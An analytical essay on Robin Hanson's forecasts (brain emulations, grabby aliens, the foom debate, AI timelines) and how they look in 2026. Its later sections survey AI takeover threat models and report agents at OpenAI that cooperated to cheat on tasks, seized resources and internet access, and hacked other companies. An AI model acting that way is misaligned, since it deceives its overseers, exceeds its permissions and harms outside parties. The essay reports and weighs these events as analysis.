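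Caplan also thinks ems would start out as slaves. He argues on Econlib (2016) that most people wouldn't regard them as human, so the law wouldn't protect them and their makers could do whatever was most profitable. In his view, the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that the owner can't tell how much the worker can do. An owner could run a few dozen copies of an em, threaten them with death, see what they achieve and demand as much from all the others.

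Hanson replied that most workers in history haven't been slaves, even where competition was fierce, and that threats of pain help mainly with routine physical labor. He models an em on one of the few hundred most productive people alive, and he doubts that torture would improve their work. Caplan's counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built the bomb while fearing execution. Their work shows that people can be creative in fear, but not that fear works better than pay and ambition over a whole career. Caplan's test would also show an owner what a frightened em can do, which may be less than a willing one could. Hanson seems more convincing about productivity. But he claimed only that there was no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves. He never claimed that they would be free, and by leaving this open his forecast omits much of what an em would care about.

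Caplan also objected to Hanson treating ems as people. He said Hanson had only pretended to avoid philosophy, since he calls ems our "descendants" and hardly discusses biological humans. Hanson called this a matter of language and emphasis. He said that very little happens to the humans in his scenario, and that a book that kept replacing "people" with some neutral phrase would be unreadable. This is a fair defense of the economics, which depends only on what ems do, but anyone who wants to know whether the em era would be good or bad still needs to know whether ems are people.

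Caplan also worried about the retired humans. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the risk would be about 40 percent per human year. That figure assumes about a hundred em generations per human year. At Hanson's typical em speed, there would be about forty generations of 25 years each, and the risk would still be 18 percent. Hanson said he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what happens after the em era, which lasts a year or two.

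Scott Alexander accepted most of the book's economics but thought employers would go much further than choosing docile people. He expected them to drug and edit ems until the ems thought only about the task at hand. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that breaks make people more productive, that wandering minds notice hidden problems, and that love and friendship help people work together. A reader pointed out that an edited em needing 10 percent less computing power could take over a whole industry. Hanson's argument about copying supports this point because it implies that small advantages spread very far. His humanlike ems are therefore more believable at the start of the era than at the end.

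Alexander also doubted that ems would come first, because software not copied from a human brain might reach human ability sooner. Hanson didn't contest this in his reply, and wrote that he claimed less expertise on how likely his starting assumption was. He took ems seriously partly because he estimated that ordinary software was centuries away from human ability.

### How far brain emulation has come

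So far, Alexander's doubt looks right. AI systems that aren't copies of human brains now write software and prove theorems, while the most complete working model of a legged animal is a simplified version of a fruit fly.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces both behavior and its causes inside the brain. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't.

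Of Hanson's three technologies, computers are the closest to ready. According to the web summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, simulating a human brain would take about 10 billion billion operations per second and one to three million gigabytes of memory. Researchers have already run simplified simulations near that scale to test whether it can be done.

Scanning is much further behind. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a worm with about 300 neurons and for the fruit fly, which has about 140,000. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the largest piece mapped in comparable detail is a cubic millimeter, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about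 $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that checking the wiring of a single mouse brain by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion.

The cell models may be the hardest part to judge, because nobody knows which biological details matter. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but usually not how strongly they respond, and nobody has yet recorded even nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. The Allen Institute, a Seattle research center one of whose scientists co-wrote the report, thinks a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

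Two experiments from 2026 show how easily people can overrate progress. In March the company Eon Systems described a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean off dust and then eats. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that simulated tastes and touches excite the matching neurons in a model of the fly's brain. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads a few output neurons and passes their signals to leg controllers, which the team had trained separately to imitate real flies. The brain model doesn't learn or get hungry.

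In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) then connected the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons and trained a separate network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked like a real fly, although worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the added network, and a randomly wired brain would have worked equally well. This matters for ems because an em is valuable only if its skill comes from the person scanned. Engineers who have to train the skill in afterward might as well train an ordinary AI.

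Larger projects are starting. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, along with doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Such a model need not copy any one person, so researchers could learn a lot from it without it being an em.

Hanson's argument that wages fall toward the cost of hardware also applies to AI, because any software that can do a job can be copied. His claims about ems' friendships, their need for breaks and their reluctance to rob retirees don't apply to AI, because they rely on ems being human.

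### The Great Filter and the hard steps

One reader of Overcoming Bias calculated that an economy doubling every month could surround the sun with solar collectors in about two years. If any civilization near us had done something like that long ago, astronomers should be able to see it. In the 1990s Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it rare for dead matter to lead to a civilization that spreads visibly through space. The filter could lie mostly in our past, for example if life hardly ever begins, or mostly in our future, if civilizations like ours usually die out. Finding that life starts easily would be bad news, because it would leave more of the filter ahead of us.

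Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, turn this idea into a model with numbers. They build on the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 proposal that evolution had to pass several hard steps, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If step *i* would take *a*ᵢ years on average, and *t* is much shorter than any of these times, the chance that all *n* steps are complete by time *t* is approximately

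*P*(*t*) ≈ *t*ⁿ / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ).

The difficulty of the steps affects only the constant, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2⁶, or 64. Cancer researchers use the same formula, because a cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous.

Under this formula, humanity seems to have appeared early. With *n* = 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. About 95 percent of stars outlast the sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, so most civilizations should arise around small stars in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues combine this effect with estimates of when stars form. If some planets remain habitable for more than a trillion years, today falls within the first 1 percent of the dates at which advanced life appears. If none remains habitable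 for more than 10 billion years, today still falls within roughly the first 10 percent.

One possible solution to the puzzle is that small stars can't support advanced life, perhaps because their flares are too violent or because one side of the planet always faces the star. Hanson and his coauthors reply that this assumes life must follow a path close to Earth's, and that many of these problems would hardly matter on a planet covered by ocean. But nobody has observed life on such a planet, so the puzzle depends on a guess that life is possible there.

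### A deadline set by other civilizations

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that humans appeared early because later civilizations never get a chance to arise. It defines a grabby civilization as one that expands fast, visibly changes the space it holds and stops other civilizations from arising there. If such civilizations will soon fill the universe, anyone who sees an empty sky must live before that happens. The explanation doesn't require every civilization to expand, because a few that do would eventually hold almost everything.

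The model has three parameters:

- **The number of hard steps.** In Carter's model, each hard step takes about the same time on average, and so does the time left over at the end. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left for complex life, out of a window of 5.4 billion. Dividing the window by 1.1 gives 4.9 equal stretches, or about 3.9 steps. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, and the same calculation gives 12.5 steps. The authors use 6 as a middle value and consider 3 to 12 plausible.
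- **How often grabby civilizations are born.** The authors treat the present, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. This fixes the rate to within a factor of about two.
- **How fast they expand.** Slow expanders would show up as patches in our sky, most of them far larger than the full moon. If they travel at close to the speed of light, we see nothing, because almost anywhere we could see them from, they would already have arrived. Since we see no patches, the authors conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

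In their abstract, Hanson and his coauthors estimate that grabby civilizations now control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The main text gives the share as a third to a half. The share and the time until a meeting are both averages over the possible birth dates, and the detailed results vary much more. With six steps and expansion at half the speed of light, in the middle half of cases 17 to 68 percent of space is already taken and a meeting is about 0.5 to 2.2 billion years away. With twelve steps and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light, the wait is 0.2 to 0.9 billion years.

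The first of these scenarios fits poorly with the fact that we see no alien civilizations, because in it at least three quarters of new grabby civilizations can already see another one when they begin. So if six is the right number of steps, grabby civilizations probably expand at well above half the speed of light, or else they change the space they occupy too subtly for us to have noticed.

The model is also discouraging for anyone searching for quiet aliens, who don't expand. With six steps, we should expect another quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for each grabby one. To expect one to be active there now, the ratio would have to exceed 10 million, assuming that each lasts a million years. But a ratio that high would mean that civilizations like ours almost never expand, so the Great Filter would lie ahead of us.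 Respondents to a Twitter poll by one of the authors put the ratio for humanity at about 2.5, and people that hopeful about our future should expect no other civilizations in our galaxy.

### Why are we not grabby ourselves?

The birth-rate estimate uses humanity's date as if we were about to become a grabby civilization, although we may never become one. Hanson and his coauthors answer with an analogy. If someone who can jump half a meter on Earth judges that she could jump 1.3 meters on a strange planet, she has learned something about that planet's gravity even if she never jumps there. Similarly, the date at which we could start expanding is evidence about when grabby civilizations arise, whether or not we expand. This works if expanding and non-expanding civilizations arise at similar times, as the model assumes.

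A harder version of the objection concerns observers. If grabby civilizations fill the universe and last for billions of years, most of the people who ever live may live inside one, yet we live outside. A deadline explains why outsiders live early, but not why we are outsiders. Hanson and his co-authors consider only civilizations that can see they are outside, so the question doesn't arise in their calculations. Whether that is legitimate depends on which observers we should count ourselves among, and philosophers disagree about that. One popular rule, the self-indication assumption, favors theories that contain more observers in our position. Hanson and his co-authors note that it would favor a world with many quiet civilizations for each grabby one, where our descendants would be less likely to become grabby.

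In 2021, Hanson and his coauthors knew of no published criticism of the idea that some hard steps had occurred, but in 2025 Daniel Mills and colleagues published one in *Science Advances*. They argued that events such as the origin of complex cells may look unlikely only because they seem to have happened once. Similar lineages could have arisen and died out without a trace, or the first to succeed could have crowded out later ones. On this view, humans appeared when they did because Earth's surface, and especially its oxygen, had only recently become suitable for them.

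The 2021 model can account for part of this, because it allows for long delays as well as hard steps. Delays shorten the time available for hard steps and so lower their estimated number, *n*. But if delays explain nearly all of Earth's history, *n* falls toward zero and long-lived planets no longer have such an overwhelming advantage. Humanity would then look much less early, leaving little for a deadline to explain. Grabby aliens might still exist, but the date of our appearance would give us little reason to believe in them.

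## Why Hanson doubted a sudden AI takeover and early work on AI risk

Hanson thinks most technological progress comes from many people making small improvements. He sees few leaps in technology like the handful of hard steps in the grabby aliens model, which are rare evolutionary leaps on which everything later depends. He expects AI to follow this pattern of gradual progress, so he considers foom, the sudden takeover he debated with Yudkowsky in 2008, possible but unlikely. For a long time he also thought human-level AI was a century or more away. Either claim could be true without the other, but he used both to argue that most work on AI risk was premature.

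### Why one project can't outrun the world

Hanson set out the argument in "I Still Don't Get Foom", a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias. He had just read *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a project whose AI starts to drive its own improvement and then passes the combined ability of humanity. Bostrom thought this was more likely to take somewhere between minutes and years than to take decades. Hanson complained that Bostrom spent 300 pages on how to control such a system but hardly argued that one would appear.

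Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean average ability across many mental tasks. Each task uses many specialized modules, and a system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good ones. Evolution produced the brain's modules, and programmers have slowly built up libraries of them for computers. On this view, an inventor could not improve intelligence as a whole by improving any single part.

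Modules mostly improve through small gains, many of which have to wait until hardware is cheap enough. A team that finds a gain usually sells access to it, which funds more research but also lets others build on it. Keeping the discovery secret would protect the team's lead but give up that revenue. Hanson added that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of overall architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

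Foom therefore requires one small project to innovate faster than everyone else put together. To match the rest of the world, a project that starts with a ten-thousandth of the world's resources must double relative to everyone else about 13 times, or once every two days if it has four weeks. Hanson saw no reason why better software, which makes it easier to write more software, would help the project much more than its rivals. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and picturing a blacksmith who forges an industry for himself and brandishes it in the town square.

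Yudkowsky was asking a slightly different question. In the abstract of his 2013 technical report, posted as *New report*, he identifies the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much an AI can improve minds by applying its own thinking to their design. High returns would make progress fast. Hanson wanted to know why one project would get those returns while its rivals didn't. Anyone arguing for foom has to answer both questions.

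In a 2017 post, Hanson allowed that a small team might take over by becoming vastly better than the rest of the world at theft instead of innovation, which would get around some of these premises. Breaking into computers probably takes fewer skills than improving every kind of software, so the argument from thousands of modules is weaker here.

### Betterness, and an exception for ems

In "The Betterness Explosion" (2011), Hanson made the same point with a parody in which someone discovers the basics of a theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer and better at improving the theory. After a few rounds this person rules the world, so we had better make sure the discoverer is nice. Hanson thought "intelligence" in the foom story meant little more than mental betterness.

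Readers of Overcoming Bias objected that nothing links a better cup of tea to a better car, whereas many mental abilities might well share a common mechanism. Hanson replied that theories of betterness can exist but are unlikely to add much power. Another reader argued that no theory is needed, because someone with a mind in software could add some neurons, test whether it runs mazes better, and keep the change if it does. I think this is the better objection, because fast, general improvement would still be possible even if Hanson's doubts about grand theories are right.

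Hanson made an exception for ems. An em that almost works is nearly useless, so the first team to get one fully working might gain a great deal at once. That team would be moving intelligence from humans to machines, which can be much faster than creating it.

### AlphaGo Zero and lumpiness

Lumpiness is the degree to which progress in a field comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. A striking example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google DeepMind. It learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, and within three days it went from no skill to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, uses it to argue that AI spends little or no time at the level of top professionals before surpassing them. It adds that Go programs had gone from never beating the weakest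 professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson agreed that the earlier program AlphaGo was a lump, but said it was no bigger than others in 70 years of computing. The most cited academic papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is the same in every field, including mathematics. The record of the best locomotives since about 1800 also has jumps, but the biggest make up a small part of the total gain.

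Citations are a weak measure here because they reflect how researchers assign credit, not how much each idea improved a machine. AlphaGo Zero is also limited evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practice against itself without limit. The result shows that a simple method can pass human level very quickly at one task, but not that it could do so at thousands of tasks together.

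The arrival of humans is a harder case for Hanson. He told AI Impacts that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that modest improvements in watching, copying and speaking probably took our ancestors past a threshold, after which they could accumulate culture and took off. So small changes can have enormous effects once they cross a threshold. In 2023 he answered that large parts of the existing world grew together in the human, farming and industrial revolutions. That fits farming and industry better than the arrival of humans, when one primate species left all the others behind.

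### How twenty years became several centuries

An AI could arrive slowly and soon, or suddenly and late, so Hanson needed a separate argument about timing. His 2012 estimate of two to four centuries rests on a simple formula. If a field has covered a fraction *f* of the distance to human ability in twenty years, and the pace stays the same, the time remaining is

20 × (1 − *f*) / *f* years.

An answer of 10 percent, for example, leaves 180 years.

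Hanson kept adding other researchers' answers to *AI Progress Estimate* until 2017. Claire Cardie said that natural language processing had come 20 percent of the way, which leaves 80 years at that pace. Wendy Hall put computer-assisted training at less than 1 percent, which leaves about 2,000 years. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human ability twenty years earlier. To turn such answers into one forecast, AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* assumes that progress continues at a constant average pace and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. This gives about 372 years for Hanson's survey.

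Coefficient Giving pointed out that the respondents were people Hanson happened to ask. Other polls gave much earlier dates. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists several from 2009 to 2014, most with a median between 2035 and 2050. Hanson attributed the gap to near and far thinking. A researcher who has struggled with one problem for twenty years remembers the obstacles, while someone asked about AI in general tends to answer from a neat theory. He also noticed that asking when most workers would lose their jobs produced dates about twice as far off as asking when computers could do nearly everything.

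Another possible explanation, suggested in AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, is that researchers expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce the full range of human skills, in which case the median subfield doesn't matter. That is close to what happened with language models.

The survey also included signs that progress was accelerating. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* counts only one researcher who had seen acceleration, but Hanson's own list has three more from 2015 and 2016. All three dated it to the previous two to five years, when neural networks were starting to beat older methods. Acceleration can greatly shorten the estimated time remaining. If a field covers 10 percent of the distance in twenty years and its pace doubles every twenty years, it has about 49 years to go, instead of the 180 it would need at a constant pace.

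### Big pipes and small pipes

By 2016 many people thought that neural networks were about to transform the economy. In his post *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, Hanson compared them to an invention that improves only the very largest pipes. Such an invention makes for dramatic demonstrations, but the total gain is modest because most of the value of pipes is in small ones. He thought the gain from neural networks would be similarly modest because they needed plentiful data and skilled staff, while most firms would do better to clean up their data and run a simple regression.

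Hanson also said what would show him wrong. If the boom were going to remake the economy within two decades, he argued, the new methods should already be bringing in huge revenues across many applications, and investors should be bidding up stock prices far more than they had. Self-driving cars alone wouldn't count, since losing most driving jobs over a few decades would be within the normal range of automation. He wanted to see ten more occupations of that size automated in the same period.

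Hanson expected slow change because jobs differ enormously in how good a machine has to be to do them. In *This Time Isn't Different*, he supposes that these thresholds are spread fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude. If they cover twenty factors of ten and machines improve tenfold every five years, machines take over another 5 percent of jobs every five years. Automating all jobs then takes a century, even though the machines improve exponentially. The conclusion depends on both numbers, and Hanson had no direct measurement of either.

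### The case for waiting

Hanson told AI Impacts that a dozen people working on AI risk could be fine, and perhaps a hundred if the work also advanced subjects such as decision theory. But he complained that the topic took up far too much of the attention of people who think seriously about the future. He argued that people who wait will know more about the systems they have to control, and that money invested in the meantime will grow. He also said that most useful safety work in the past began with concrete designs.

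Foom would be an exception, because nobody could fix anything once it had started. If AI is expected in two hundred years but will come as a single jump at a random time, the chance of it coming next year is about half a percent, which Hanson agreed was high enough to act on. If progress consists of many small steps, the date varies much less around the average, and people who are halfway through those steps can be fairly sure that AI won't arrive within five years.

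In the post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (June 2022), he applied this to ordinary losses of control. If an AI that schedules taxis stops sending them to waiting passengers, the firm will notice and replace it. An AI that runs a whole firm might stop obeying the investors, but human managers sometimes do that too, and it mostly hurts the firm's owners. Liability insurance could cover accidents that harm bystanders. Competition would limit the remaining harm, since people would have their own AI advisers and could switch to other suppliers.

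### Danger without foom

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slower catastrophe, in which people gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure. In a reply called "Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?", Hanson read Christiano as describing an agency problem, the difficulty of getting someone you hire to serve your interests instead of their own, and said that economists had not found the problem to be worse with smarter agents. By Hanson's account, Christiano answered that he hadn't meant an agency problem and was worried about a redistribution of wealth, which left Hanson "baffled". Economists have mostly studied human agents whom courts can punish and employers can replace, so the lack of such a finding is weak evidence about agents much smarter than anyone supervising them.

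The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputed the idea that competition would protect people. European colonizers joined forces against native peoples even while they fought each other, and he expected AIs to do the same to humans. Hanson doubted that AIs would naturally unite this way, since each would begin in the service of particular people within a human society. Kokotajlo then imagined an Atlantis that hires Europeans as servants and craftsmen until they run its whole economy, and asked whether the Europeans' humble start would keep the Atlanteans safe. He also suggested that there might be no rival factions at all, because many AIs could be copies of one model. I think this last point is his strongest objection, because copies of one model may all fail in the same way instead of restraining each other as competing firms do.

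The case for waiting also has to account for the time it takes to build a research field. The AI Impacts interviewers asked whether it made sense to start building one early. Hanson answered that nobody in the year 1000 should have founded a field to study nuclear war, and that the time to build a field is just before using it. The right time to start therefore depends on when AI is expected to arrive. If training a field takes a decade, starting in 2015 was far too early for AI in 2200 but about right for AI in the late 2020s.

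### The premises in 2026

The forecast of a century or more now looks badly wrong. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025, has reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year. These are mostly software tasks, and task length is not the same as Hanson's thresholds for jobs. Still, if machines crossed one of his factors of ten every year, the century in the example above would shrink to twenty years.

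General models have also weakened the premise about modules. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind systems that specialist companies built for forecasting. Tillman (2026) credits a speed-up in general AI progress largely to one technique, letting models use more computing power while they work on a problem. Hanson may still be right that intelligence consists of thousands of parts, but one training run can now improve many of them together, so a project doesn't have to build them one at a time.

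Training on human writing also resembles his exception for ems, since it moves a lot of human skill into a machine at once. Unlike ems, though, language models were useful even when they only half worked. Companies sold them, competitors copied them, and the world got several years of warning.

By the test Hanson set in 2016, the AI boom has not been a bust. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that a first-day rise valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. A company that large no longer fits the definition of foom, which starts with a tiny share of the world's resources. It would also need to grow much less before it could dominate everyone else, so evidence against foom is less reassuring than it was in 2014.

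Hanson's expectations about competition held up better. In late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, ranked first on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). Three weeks later, Google's next model ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the tester's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

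Selling access has helped outsiders catch up, as Hanson expected. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a test in which AI systems try to improve other AI models. The best score rose from 9.9 percent in September 2025 to 23.2 percent in March 2026. By August, the company Intology had reached 44.7 percent by adding its own software, Locus, to Anthropic's Opus 5. Anthropic's more powerful Fable 5 scored 41.8 percent without Locus.

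But the labs may not be selling their best models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Hanson assumed that a project that kept its innovations to itself would run short of money. A lab can now earn billions from its second-best model while using its best for research, so close scores among public models don't show that the labs' private models are equally close.

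It is unclear how much AI speeds up that research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Even a large speed-up would not undermine Hanson's argument against foom if all the leading labs got it at about the same time.

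His remark in 2022 that no AI system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup" has held up less well. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the year by Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), describes agents that broke loose inside OpenAI from May onward. Groups of them cooperated to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access, and in July some hacked other companies. People did shut them down, as Hanson would have predicted. But OpenAI didn't disclose the problem until the end of July, and the agents' cooperation gives some support to Kokotajlo's view.

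### Hanson's view since 2022

In "Foom Update" (May 2022), Hanson granted that architecture had substantially affected the performance of recent systems. He still saw no sign of foom, partly because these systems did "basically zero" self-improvement. That was a fair description at the time, but Clark's figures show it no longer holds.

Hanson restated his position in March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, in "AI Risk, Again". He expected AI to dominate the economy sometime in the next few centuries, after a transition of about a decade, which he thought would give ordinary testing plenty of time to reveal dangerous behavior. He also accepted that AIs might be harder to control than human managers. Leaders of organizations already take some of the gains for themselves, and he thought people could tolerate two or four times as much loss because they would be growing richer so fast. He worried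 more that fear would halt AI progress altogether, as he believed regulation had largely halted progress in nuclear power.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar outside view with less interest in the far future. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate species.

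Hanson came to see that habit as the main source of disagreement. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay excerpted in Panickssery (2023), he asks why people are so willing to "other" AIs, and suggests that the answer is partly prejudice against "a metal mind". He had told AI Impacts in 2019 that people would build the first AIs to serve human ends and fit into human society. In his view, the AIs' values might drift later, but human values have always drifted too, and no generation has managed to control its descendants.

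The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the charge in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* and agrees that fear of AI can turn into an ugly wish for control, but he doubts that the law would keep protecting humans once AIs held most of the hard power. People can reject prejudice against AIs and still want to know what would restrain the AIs. Hanson returned to the subject on September 25, 2026, in a post called "Don't Other AIs". He began it by asking the chatbot Grok to describe how people usually treat outsiders.
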